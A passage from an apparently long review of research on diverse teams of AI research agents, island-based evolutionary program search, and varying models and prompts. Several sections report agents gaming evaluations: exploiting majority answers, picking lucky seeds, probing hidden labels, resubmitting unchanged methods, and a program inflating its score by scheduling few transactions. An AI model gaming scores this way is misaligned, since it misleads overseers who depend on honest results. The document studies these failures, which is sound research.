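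Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it could write code and train models. The agents could also post findings to a forum, upload code for the others to use, and submit unlimited predictions for scoring.

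The agents had two advantages in this comparison. Two researchers working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. The researchers also only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents found much better methods than the four the researchers tuned, but an agent may not do better than a researcher in the same number of hours.

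### How much of the score was real

Wen and colleagues also built versions of the task in which the student judges whether mathematics answers or pieces of code are correct. The agents found ways to score well on these without solving the research problem. They noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often the right one, and they ran the code to see whether it worked. In other cases, agents trained models with many random seeds and kept the one that scored best by luck, or changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to work out the hidden label. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones.

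This is why the main runs used chat replies, which are harder to game. But the agents could still submit as many times as they liked, so luck may account for some of the 0.97. Adding agents makes this problem worse. If all the methods were equally good and chance varied each score with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of nine scores would be about 0.07 too high on average, and the best of a thousand about 0.16 too high.

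A later study with tighter controls suggests that the temptation to cheat is common even when it rarely helps. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had a monitor check the agents' code before each method could run. They still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score.

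The weak-to-strong methods partly carried over to new settings. The best one also worked on mathematics and code after some tuning, while another worked on mathematics but not on code. Wen and colleagues then used Anthropic's production training system to try a method with a PGR of 0.78 on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they did not draw out the larger model's preferences properly, since they tried only one way of asking for them. But the agents had spent a combined 800 hours on one dataset and one pair of small models, and their methods tended to exploit features of both.

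### With and without assigned directions

Each of the nine agents started with an assigned research direction that was vague enough to leave the concrete ideas to the agent. Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine without assigned directions, which improved more slowly and ended with a lower PGR.

The researchers had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families, such as data filtering, distillation and self-training, in which the student learns from labels it produced itself. They then calculated the Shannon entropy across the agents at each point in the run to measure how widely their ideas were spread among the families. The undirected team soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, while the directed team stayed spread out even though its members could read each other's findings from the beginning.

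Some of the successes came from directions the researchers had expected to fail. One method, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels were most consistent with which examples the student represented as similar. Another, with a PGR of 0.62, relied more on examples where the student's error fell during training. A laboratory that assigned agents only to directions its staff found promising might have missed these methods.

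In development tests, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific starting ideas, and the agents made much less progress with them. Many of the ideas again involved self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced this overlap but did not remove it. Other ideas sounded sensible but failed, and agents that had committed to them wasted computing time.

The evidence for the directed start is weaker than 800 agent-hours may suggest, because Wen and colleagues describe only one team in each condition. The nine members of a team read each other's findings, so one lucky discovery can improve all their results. Each team is therefore closer to one observation than to nine when comparing the two conditions.

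Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a similar idea with more repetition. They used teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8, and each team tried to correct one fault in a small open model, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Before proposing a method, each agent read the team's shared literature survey, a forum, and a leaderboard with the code of every earlier method. It then had about 30 minutes of training time to try its own.

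The teams hardly varied their approach. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference tuning. Chen, Wen and Kirchner attribute this to the dominant literature. That fits the suspicion that copies lean towards popular sources, but all five agents also read the same survey, which may have contributed. The teams did change methods on two of the faults, moving from imitation of good answers to preference tuning once preference tuning scored better.

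In the test of starting directions, the teams tried to stop a model from complying with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past the model's training. Seven teams had no human guidance, seven had all five agents start from the same idea by a human researcher, and seven had each agent start from a different one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner sorted the methods into eight families and measured entropy in bits, so the effective number of families is 2 raised to the entropy. Teams given five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, or about 3.7 families, while teams given a single idea started at 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families. This difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were down to about 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families, and their scores did not clearly differ.

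The nine directions lasted in one study, but the five human ideas in the other did not. The instructions may partly explain this. The jailbreak teams had to give the human idea a fair try but could then drop it if another method clearly won, and they could see on the leaderboard which one was winning. The problems also differed. Stopping jailbreaks already had a large literature, while most of the published methods for weak-to-strong training scored only around 0.2, so copies working on that problem had no obvious favourite to adopt. Since the test with seven teams per condition found no lasting benefit, a directed start on its own looks like an unreliable way to keep copies working on different approaches.

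Losing variety also does not always hurt results. Across the ten faults, the variety of methods stayed level or fell slightly while scores kept rising. For deception, the agents' best method and the best human idea both relied on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. Part of the convergence may therefore come from the problem rather than from the copies' common training.

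But the copies could have used more unusual methods without scoring lower. In two further runs, Chen, Wen and Kirchner let an agent test a method only if another model rated it surprising enough. The novelty rating of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, and the scores matched or beat those of the ordinary runs. In a separate check of the models' behaviour in conversation, the unusual method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

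### Lowering variety on purpose

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) directly changed the variety among an agent's draft solutions to test the effect on performance. It used MLE-bench, a collection of past machine-learning competitions in which an agent earns a medal if its result would have ranked high enough among the human entries. An agent writes five drafts and then improves on them. As it drafts, it sees descriptions of its earlier drafts and is normally asked for something different, but in the low-variety condition it was asked for something similar.

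As intended, the change led agents to use no more than two kinds of model across their five drafts in 70% of tasks, up from 40%. Over 22 tasks, the medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one search procedure and from 47.0% to 38.6% with another.

About half of this drop came from two text-processing tasks. The low-variety agents kept trying to use the language model T5, could not get it to work, and ran out of time. The ordinary agents also failed with T5, but they had other drafts to fall back on. Variety here partly protected agents from their own coding failures, so agents that coded better would need less of it. The rest of the drop could come from the narrower search or from another change to the prompt, since only the ordinary agents had instructions to begin with a simple draft and end with advanced ones.

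The five drafts came from one agent's search, not from five separate copies. But the experiment suggests that shared information need not make ideas alike. Agents in both conditions read about earlier drafts, and the instruction determined whether they avoided those drafts or imitated them.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues also looked at 11,000 runs with six models and found a correlation of 0.57 between variety and medal rate. This is weaker evidence that variety improves results, because the stronger models were also the more varied ones. *FML-bench* (2025), another test of machine-learning agents, partly separates variety from model strength. Among agents running on the same model, those that explored more widely tended to do better, but when the agent stayed the same and the model changed, variety did not determine how well the agent did.

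### Two agents build the same feature

Agents can duplicate each other's work even when they share notes. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of CORAL, a system whose parallel agents choose their own experiments and keep shared notes. The task was to rewrite a software library in assembly language. Two agents started from the same version, built the same feature and got the same score. They overlapped again on the next feature, although one had posted a note claiming it.

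A human colleague might also miss such a note, but two copies with the same program and notes are more likely than two people to choose the same next step. In another CORAL run, on a program for graphics chips, the agents found their last improvement after 231 million tokens. The run continued to a billion tokens, during which the agents kept declaring their solutions optimal. They used no tools in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions.

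Zhang and colleagues built a system in which an "advisor" agent, instead of the workers, chooses each worker's experiment after reading a summary of all the results. Workers cannot see each other's files, and both they and the advisor start every session with an empty context. On every task, this system had a better result at the end of the budget than CORAL and two other systems. When the task was to speed up a program for a simulated processor, each of its three runs beat all nine runs of the other systems. Most of the other comparisons used one run per system.

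On four software engineering tasks, Zhang and colleagues' system was behind its best rival after a quarter of the budget but ahead at the end. Lazer and Friedman's less connected groups showed the same pattern, although Zhang and colleagues' system differs from its rivals in more than communication. A test of the system's separate parts gives clearer support for isolating workers. When workers could see more than their own assignment and results, the final program was 5 to 11 processor cycles slower after a short continuation, but 224 slower after a full run. When Zhang and colleagues removed the advisor's assignments, the workers repeatedly built the same feature.

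This arrangement has one leader and many followers, like a large human team, but the leader, the advisor, kept the workers from repeating each other. In the discussion experiments, a leader usually had the opposite effect because the collaborators were told to build on the leader's ideas. So a leader can narrow a group's work by asking the others to develop one idea, or widen it by giving them different ones. The advisor used less than 0.6% of the tokens, so reading reports took little compute, though the groups had at most 15 workers.

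### Sharing with and without roles

*AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of running four agents on the same problem. The agents either worked independently, shared what they had learned, or shared what they had learned and also had specialised roles. Each role had its own research orientation, background knowledge and skills, but every agent still worked on the whole problem. The task was to speed up GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. The agents ran on either GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker OpenAI model. The table shows how each form of sharing changed the kernel's running time compared with independent work.

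| Model and kernel | Sharing | Sharing with roles |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, L1P63 | −9.0% | −10.3% |
| Astra, L2P71 | −13.0% | −25.7% |
| Astra, L3P10 | −16.3% | −27.5% |
| Astra, L3P19 | −0.6% | −1.9% |
| Luna, L1P63 | +30.9% | −12.1% |
| Luna, L2P71 | +13.4% | −25.0% |
| Luna, L3P19 | −10.6% | −20.3% |

Sharing alone made all four kernels faster with Astra, but with Luna it made two of three slower. Luna has no result for the fourth kernel because its agents never produced a correct program for it. Zhou and colleagues point out that a finding may hold for one program but mislead an agent working on another. A weaker model may be worse at recognizing which findings apply to its own program, though they did not test this.

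Sharing with roles gave the fastest kernel in all seven cases. Each figure comes from a single run, but if the three arrangements were equally good, one named in advance would have only about a 1 in 2,200 chance of winning all seven. The reason it won is less clear. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how varied the agents' approaches were or test roles without sharing, and the arrangements may have used different amounts of computing. The roles may have helped because they made the agents differ, or because they came with useful knowledge about kernels.

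Two other results favour sharing. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the forum from a team working on sycophancy, the team achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement, down from 23.3%, again in a single run. In Wen and colleagues' development tests, agents did best when each had a local copy of all the findings, and less well with a searchable database, where they found only what they thought to look for.

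### Starting again with an empty context

The agents that declared their work finished had long histories. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, suspected that these histories were the problem. They gave the same programming contest puzzle, drawing as many valuable rectangles as possible on a grid, to one agent, to four separate agents, and to a team of four that could read each other's programs. Once progress had stalled, they continued each run in two ways. The agents either carried on as before or restarted with only the best program, losing their conversations and all other earlier programs. Each agent then made 30 more attempts, and the researchers repeated each continuation three times.

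| Group | Gain from carrying on | Gain from a fresh start |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Four agents that read each other's programs | 1.4% | 9.2% |

The team stalled despite communicating, and a fresh start helped all three groups. Starting fresh was also cheaper, at about $15 instead of $25 for the team, because the agents no longer had to reread a long history. The repeats varied too much for the gap between 7.0% and 9.2% to show that communication made fresh starts more useful.

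The agents had become cautious before the team's first fresh start. Their typical edit on this puzzle shrank from about 150 lines of code to 30, and their reasoning per attempt fell from about 28,000 tokens to 7,000. On another task, a single agent said it had reached the practical limit when its program took 1,710 processor cycles. It later cut this to 1,644, and a team with fresh starts reached 1,077.

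In one of these teams, a fresh start and communication worked together. The team had been cutting a few cycles at a time and had reached 1,201. After the fresh start, one agent made a large change to how the program reads its data, which slowed it to 1,409 cycles. A second attempt only matched the old version. The agent then added a small trick from another agent's program, which brought the count down to 1,136.

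The four agents did better after a fresh start, even though it put them all on the same program. Their own histories therefore seem to have held them back more than the similarity of their solutions did. The context that sets a copy apart from others can also discourage it from trying anything bold. The effect of a fresh start wears off, however. Edits shrank again within each new session, and on all four of Tan and colleagues' tasks, the first fresh start brought a much larger gain than the third.

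### In what sense these groups were large

These teams were small by head count, mostly four to nine members, while Wu and colleagues compared human teams of up to fifty. They resembled large teams mainly in that they shared a lot and worked toward a single target. A group with a common leaderboard learns at once which method is ahead, and the jailbreak teams soon settled on one family of methods, whether they started with five human ideas or none. The duplicated feature in the CORAL run is also a familiar coordination problem, although two agents were enough to produce it.

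All of the problems also favoured the kind of work that large human teams are known for. The researchers chose the question and the score in advance, so an agent that found a better question would have gained nothing by pursuing it. Many of the agents' methods for weak-to-strong training were new, and Wen and colleagues call a few of them "alien", but all of them were attempts to raise the same score.

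The comparison fits caution less well. Tan and colleagues' single agent had no teammates or funder to satisfy, yet a long history was enough to make its edits smaller and smaller. So a thousand separate copies would also become cautious if each kept one long session, and splitting them into smaller teams would not prevent it.

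## Can island models keep language-model search diverse?

The agents in those experiments mostly chose their own next steps, and many ended up using the same few methods. A laboratory running many copies can instead have software choose the steps. The software stores the solutions found so far in separate populations, called islands, and the model only rewrites the solutions it is given. The software also controls how much the islands exchange, so the laboratory can set the degree of separation directly.

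The approach became known through two Google DeepMind systems. According to *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), FunSearch (2023) found new mathematical constructions this way, and AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the method to algorithms and hardware kernels. OpenEvolve has since made the method available as open source.

### One cycle of the search

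Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, describe a search modelled on FunSearch. One of their tasks was to find a good rule for a travelling salesman, who has to visit 50 cities by a short route. Each candidate is a small program that picks the next city. The search then works as follows:

1. The software puts starting programs on ten islands. FunSearch puts a copy of the same program on each.
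2. It picks an island and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
3. It shows both to a language model, with the better one last, and asks for a program that is better still.
4. It runs the new program on test problems and scores it. Programs that crash or take too long are thrown away.
5. It adds the new program to an island. In FunSearch, this is the island the parents came from.
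6. Every two hours, it erases the five islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts them with the best programs from the other five.

Zhang and Lu repeated this for 2,000 to 10,000 evaluations, depending on the task. The archive stores the earlier programs, and the model sees only two programs at a time, so it does not build up the long history that made Tan and colleagues' agents cautious.

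### Keeping the best program of each kind

Islands stop one successful program from taking over the whole search, but it can still take over its own island. Suppose an island keeps only its top three programs. If three programs score 90, 89 and 88 and differ only in one constant, the island will lose a fourth that works quite differently but scores 60.

MAP-Elites, a method from evolutionary computing, avoids this by sorting programs into a grid. Each cell stands for a kind of program, such as short programs with many loops, and holds only the best one of that kind. The three similar programs then compete for one cell, while the fourth keeps its own. Zhang and Lu report that AlphaEvolve combines this method with islands.

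*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) gives a simple example of such a grid. Its system writes programs that set what a simulated robot or game player observes and what earns it a reward. One axis of the grid is how many numbers the player observes, and the other is how complex the reward code is. A run tested 30 candidates and typically filled 15 to 20 cells. Each filled cell therefore received at most two candidates on average, and the grid kept much of what the model produced.

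Someone has to choose the grid's axes, and a poor choice can hide the differences that matter. Zhang and Lu compare two programs for the traveling salesman problem that differ in a single function name. One program always goes to the nearest unvisited city and the other to the farthest. A grid based on code length would put both in the same cell and delete one of them. Zhang and Lu also found two programs with very different code that both went to the nearest city, one of them because a bug set the rest of its formula to zero.

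### Between one large team and many small ones

A search with a single island resembles the large team with a common log, because every copy builds on the same pool of programs. A search with two hundred islands and no exchange resembles two hundred laboratories that never read each other's papers. Migration, the copying of programs between islands, makes the search more like the large team.

Resets are also a form of migration, and a strong one. Suppose ten islands start with unrelated programs and exchange nothing between resets. At each reset, the software refills each of the five weaker islands from one of the five survivors, chosen at random. If luck decides which islands are weak, a random pair of islands has a 7 in 45 chance of coming from the same parent island at each reset. The chance that the pair still has different origins after ten resets is

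(38/45)^10 ≈ 0.18

After 20 hours at Zhang and Lu's pace, about 82% of pairs would descend from the same starting island. If the software reset only the weakest island each time, the share would be about 20%. Over a long run, islands can come to share a common ancestor even if they are separate most of the time.

Diversity also depends on how the system chooses parents, the programs it rewrites. In Jaswal and colleagues' system, the best program on each island moves to a neighbouring island at fixed intervals. But the software draws 70% of parents from the whole archive and only 30% from the local island, which makes it much closer to one large pool than the word "island" suggests.

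### A model that keeps returning to the same structures

Separating islands can only preserve variety that already exists or that the model produces. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested how much variety a model produces without selection. They gave a model a small program, asked it to change the program, then asked it to change the result, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, good or bad.

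The programs controlled a character on a grid, with instructions such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward". To separate large changes from small ones, Gurkan and colleagues reduced each program to a skeleton, which keeps the program's structure (the arrangement of conditions and loops) but replaces details such as "left" and "wall" with placeholders.

The main experiment consisted of 150 chains run with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, using 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs. The median chain visited only about ten structures. In 87% of chains, over 93% of the rewrites returned to a structure the chain had already visited. Many chains ended up switching back and forth between a few programs.

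A classical method that uses no language model did not converge in this way. It replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code. From the same starting programs, it reached about 143 structures per chain, so the small programming language does not explain the model's convergence.

The wording of the request made a large difference. Gurkan and colleagues ran 30 more chains for each of four wordings, and the average results are below.

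| Request to the model | Different programs | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |
| None (classical random replacement) | about 270 | about 143 |

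The three narrow results all come from requests for small changes, so the narrowness may partly come from the instructions. The comparison is also somewhat uneven because the classical method can replace most of a program in one step. But small changes can still add up to a large one over 300 rewrites if they don't keep reversing each other. Gurkan and colleagues also found that wordings with similar meanings could give very different results, and that only a few of the 50 wordings kept producing new structures.

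Diversity also depended on the model. One chain with Claude Sonnet 4 never left its first structure, while one with GPT-5 Mini reasoning before it answered visited 225 structures, more than the classical average. Gurkan and colleagues tested two models with and without reasoning, and both were more varied with reasoning. They ran only one chain for each model and wording, and most of the models were small, so the results provide little evidence about today's strongest models.

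A chain is roughly an island with one program and no selection. If each of two hundred islands can reach only ten structures, together they can reach between ten and 2,000, depending on how much they overlap. The counts for single chains don't show how large that overlap would be. Different starting programs will keep the islands apart if each island stays close to its own, but if the model moves every program towards the same few structures, the islands will become alike without exchanging anything.

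Selection might push a search out of these loops, because a high-scoring program can draw the model towards a structure it would otherwise drop. Gurkan and colleagues leave this question open. Their measure also misses some useful variety, since it would count the nearest-city and farthest-city programs as the same structure.

### Removing the islands

*Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (Li and Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports evidence that islands improve results. The paper's system, TopoFE, writes programs that add useful columns to a table of data, such as the ratio of two existing columns. A standard prediction method then uses the larger table.

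TopoFE has five islands, and each searches for a different kind of column. One combines columns by arithmetic, another computes averages and counts for groups, and a third looks for patterns over time. The fourth recodes columns, for example as ranks or frequencies, and the fifth transforms single columns, for example by taking logarithms. When an island has hardly improved for five generations, the software looks up which other island has helped it most in the past. It then prompts the language model with programs from both islands and asks for a new one that combines their ideas.

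Li and Ramakrishnan tested ten reduced versions of the system and averaged the results over 29 datasets. Merging all the islands into a single population caused the largest loss. Islands with no assigned kind of column lost less, so dividing the population may have helped by itself. Islands with assigned kinds but no exchange lost even less. Exchanging programs on a fixed schedule worked less well than waiting until an island was stuck, and borrowing from a random island was worse still.

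These results fit the idea of letting groups develop their own solutions before they share them. However, the merged version removed the separation, the exchange and the assigned kinds all at once, so the results can't show how much each contributed. The assignment is a strong form of directed start, because each island's prompt lists the operations the model may use. The prompt repeats this direction in every request, whereas the jailbreak teams in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study could abandon theirs once another method was ahead.

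A comparison with LLM-FE, the most similar earlier system, also suggests that separate populations are not enough. LLM-FE has islands too, but all of them can search for any kind of column. Li and Ramakrishnan measured variety with the exponential of an entropy, as in the effective number of ideas. On classification tasks, TopoFE's columns reached 83% of the highest possible value and LLM-FE's reached 70%. Since both systems have islands, the difference must come from something else. It could come from assigning kinds of column to the islands, but TopoFE also keeps a record of failed programs and drops columns that are nearly the same as others.

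### When more mixing helped

Zhang and Lu's software puts each new program on the island whose programs behave most like it, instead of returning it to its parents' island. To compare behaviour, the software records the steps by which each program builds its solution, such as the order in which it visits cities. It also sorts the starting programs by behaviour.

On the travelling salesman problem, the best programs from FunSearch produced routes 25.2% longer than the best known. Sorting programs by behaviour reduced this to 17.4%. The improvements on two other problems were small compared with the variation between runs, and Zhang and Lu ran each method only three times. Sorting also made programs more alike within islands and less alike between them than in FunSearch.

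They then varied how often the two programs shown to the model came from different islands. On the one problem they used for this test, results improved as the share rose from zero to one half, the highest value they tried. This seems to favour one large team. But even at one half, the system mixed islands much less than random selection would, since two programs drawn at random from ten islands of equal size would come from different islands about 90% of the time.

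Mixing parents also did little to blend the islands, because the software sorted every new program by its behaviour. When Zhang and Lu did not sort the starting programs, results were much worse even with the same amount of mixing. Such islands are more like the cells of a MAP-Elites grid than isolated laboratories. Like the exchange in TopoFE, they let the model combine different approaches while the archive keeps them apart.

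### Is evolution worth its cost?

All these designs assume that improving programs over many generations is worthwhile. The obvious alternative is to ask the model for many programs separately and keep the best.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared independent sampling with ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve. They also tested an intermediate method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores, and asks for new ones. Each method had a $20 budget for each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the intermediate method did so on six.

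Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have decided some of these results. But both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming contest problems, where each method wrote 50 programs. On the kissing number problem in geometry, AlphaEvolve remained far ahead, with an arrangement of 593 vectors compared with 438 for the simple methods and 402 for ShinkaEvolve. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert knowledge, so this result does not show that its search method made the difference.

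How people formulate a problem could matter more than how they search, since islands cannot find solutions that the formulation excludes. On one of the nine problems, where a lower number is better, all the methods improved the earlier result from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a wider range of functions, and all three methods they ran reached 0.3482.

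Oved and colleagues made the most careful comparison of token use. Researchers usually let each method write the same number of programs, but an evolutionary search includes earlier programs in every prompt, and its prompts grow during the run. With GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, evolutionary search used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per program, while independent sampling used 4,000 to 6,000. With a budget of 30 million tokens, a search that uses 27,000 tokens per program can write about 1,100 programs, while sampling at 5,000 tokens per program can write 6,000.

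They replayed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks and compared them with independent samples at equal token cost. One of the systems was OpenEvolve, which uses islands and an archive. In 12 of the 15 comparisons, evolution scored at most 5% higher than sampling, and in one of those it scored slightly lower. In the other three, all on the same geometry problem, it scored 23% to 28% higher. The table gives evolution's score divided by sampling's, with the range over the three systems, and includes smaller tests with two other models.

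| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles (geometry) | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | not tested |
| Circle packing (geometry) | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | not tested |
| Sending data between cloud sites | 0.99–1.05 | not tested | 1.53–1.59 |
| Ordering database transactions | 1.02–1.04 | not tested | 1.15–1.25 |
| Scheduling requests to a language model | 1.00 | not tested | 1.06–1.15 |

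The Gemini results are the best evidence here for evolution. With that model, evolution led by 30% on average, and it led by more than 50% on the task of sending data between cloud sites, where the methods had been nearly equal before. Differences in cost don't explain this, because evolution still led by an average of 31% when each method wrote the same number of programs. The value of evolution must therefore depend on how well a given model writes programs from scratch and how well it improves them.

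The comparison may also underestimate evolution. Oved and colleagues had a limited pool of samples, so they stopped at about a fifth of the evolutionary programs they had. By then, sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still improving. Small differences can also matter. On circle packing in Gideoni and colleagues' study, independent samples reached 2.632 and the best result was 2.636. The difference is about 0.15%, but in mathematics it separates a new record from an ordinary attempt.

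Selection can also spread a way of cheating through a population. On the transaction task, one evolutionary system first appeared to be five times as good as sampling, but its winning program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this trick. After Oved and colleagues excluded such programs, the system's lead fell to 2%. If the winning program on one island uses such a trick, migration and resets will spread it to the others.

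### When islands are likely to help

A search needs islands only if good solutions take many steps to build. The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues found that editing good programs kept producing better ones on this problem, while on the other four tasks a new sample from GPT-5 mini was almost as good as an edited program. If the model can write a near-best program in one attempt, separate populations have little to preserve.

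Even on the Heilbronn problem, the gain may come from building on earlier attempts rather than from selection or separation into islands. Gideoni and colleagues' in-between method, which built on earlier attempts but ignored their scores, reached 0.0365 on a version of this problem, the same as AlphaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve reached 0.0356, and independent sampling reached 0.0334.

Islands should also be more useful when they start with different approaches and the model can produce new ones. Before a full search, a laboratory can use a little compute to test whether the model does this by running chains without selection, as Gurkan and colleagues suggest. If the chains keep returning to a few structures, rewording the prompt may help more than adding islands, and another model might help too.

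None of these studies varied only the number of islands while keeping the model, prompts, starting programs and token budget the same. The closest evidence comes from Oved and colleagues, who divided the budget for evolution among up to 40 separate runs, in effect islands without migration, and used whichever number of runs gave the best result. Using all 40 was best in three of the 15 comparisons with GPT-5 mini, while fewer runs with more tokens each did better in the other 12.

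## Does mixing models, instructions or training help more than adding copies?

Islands can keep different approaches apart, but something must first make them different. Singer and Garzino Demo name three sources of difference between agents: random sampling, perspective (an agent's instructions and context) and constitution (its training data and architecture).

In most tests so far, varying the instructions or mixing models helped more than adding copies of the same agent. It is hard to tell how much more, because some of the comparisons also changed how good the individual agents were.

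### When added copies bring nothing new

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, count sources of information instead of agents. Two agents that reason in nearly the same way form one "effective channel", and two that follow different paths form two. Let K be the number of channels, and α the chance that a channel reveals any given piece of the evidence needed for an answer. If the channels find evidence independently, the share of the missing information that they recover is, on average, at least

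1 − e^(−αK)

The number of agents does not appear in this formula. Suppose α is 0.4 and sixteen copies all approach a problem by the same route. K is then 1 and the share is 33%, and both would be the same with a thousand copies. Replacing one copy with an agent that takes a second route raises K to 2 and the share to 55%. A third route brings the share to 70% and a fourth to 80%, so each new route adds less than the one before.

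Nobody can observe K directly, so Yang and colleagues estimate it from the similarity of the agents' texts, using the same formula as the Vendi score. This estimate can fall when a laboratory adds copies. If one agent works on each of two unrelated routes, the estimate is 2. Adding fourteen copies to the first route lowers it to about 1.3, although the group still has the information from both routes.

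### Random sampling

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues compared many ways of varying a model's ideas. They asked for ideas for new products for college students that would cost less than $50, and used ideas from students in a product design course as the human benchmark. They measured diversity as the average distance between two ideas in a pool, as Tang and Yang did. The table shows results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, except in the last two rows.

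| How the ideas arose | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Separate sessions, one idea each | 0.452 |
| Model told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.575 |
| Lists of 100 ideas, temperature 0 | 0.618 |
| Lists of 100 ideas, temperature 1 | 0.679 |
| Random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
| Step-by-step drafting and revision | 0.698 |
| Random design constraint in the prompt | 0.735 |
| Problem chosen by a student | 0.739 |
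| Random persona in the prompt | 0.757 |
| Ideas from four companies' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| Students | 0.773 |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased diversity but left it well below the students' level. A laboratory can't just keep raising the temperature, because above 1 the output often became nonsense.

Ideas varied least when each session wrote only one, which is the arrangement most like a crowd of identical copies. A session writing a long list can see its earlier ideas and avoid repeating them, but separate sessions can't see each other's ideas. So a laboratory might get more variety by having one copy write a hundred project ideas to hand out than by letting a hundred copies each choose a project.

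More ideas do eventually cover a wider range. When Terwiesch and colleagues enlarged GPT-4o's pool from 100 ideas to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea fell by about an eighth, from 0.546 to 0.478. The distance to the most isolated student idea fell even less, from 0.762 to 0.711.

### Perspective

Some instructions can add more variety than a higher temperature. In the product study, giving GPT-4o a persona, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, made its ideas nearly as varied as the students' ideas. A design constraint, such as requiring the product to fold flat to fit in an envelope, also helped. Adding a random sonnet to the prompt hardly helped, so the added material probably has to be relevant to the task. Stranger personas, such as Martians, moved GPT-4o's ideas further from the students', but those ideas still clustered together.

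Asking GPT-4o for bolder ideas backfired. It revised 100 of its own ideas twice each to make them bolder, and many ended up with similar features, particularly scents. Every idea got the same instruction, and the model seems to have made ideas bolder in only a few ways.

Prompts based on students' problems worked better because each had a different starting point. For each of 100 student ideas, the model proposed ten other products that would solve the same problem, and the researchers picked one of the ten at random. But random personas did slightly better still, so the variety does not have to come from people.

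Making instructions more detailed does not necessarily make them more varied. In a larger test than the 24-researcher one described earlier, Xu and colleagues had Claude Haiku suggest research directions to 95 AI researchers. They measured how similar each suggestion was to the closest suggestion made to anyone else. The average similarity was 0.704 when the prompt contained only a biography and publication titles, and 0.706 when it contained a detailed profile of the researcher's past work, tools and open problems. The detailed profiles made suggestions fit their recipients better, but two people in the same subfield can both have detailed profiles that lead to the same idea.

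Personas also did little for agents that share a model in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. Groups of up to sixteen identical agents answered at most 65.5% of test questions correctly by majority vote, and distinct personas raised this to 66.0%. Personas did raise the accuracy of GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, on formal logic by about 40 percentage points, but probably only because the new prompts happened to fix a problem with the form of its answers. Without personas it had scored between 0% and 6%, while guessing among the four options would give 25%.

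### Constitution

A model trained mainly on legal texts should connect concepts differently from one trained on biology. Singer and Garzino Demo also suggest mixing architectures, for example by adding systems that combine neural networks with symbolic logic. They warn that the common "mixture of experts" design does not provide this kind of diversity. Such a model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, but the sub-networks are all trained together, so they share the same blind spots.

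The tests have covered much milder differences. Yang and colleagues mixed three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which all use the transformer architecture standard for language models. Groups of two to sixteen agents either voted or debated for four rounds. The models are similar in size, so groups with the same number of agents and rounds used roughly the same computing power. The table shows the best accuracy each kind of group reached at any size, averaged over seven sets of questions.

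| Group | Vote | Debate | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones (vote / debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
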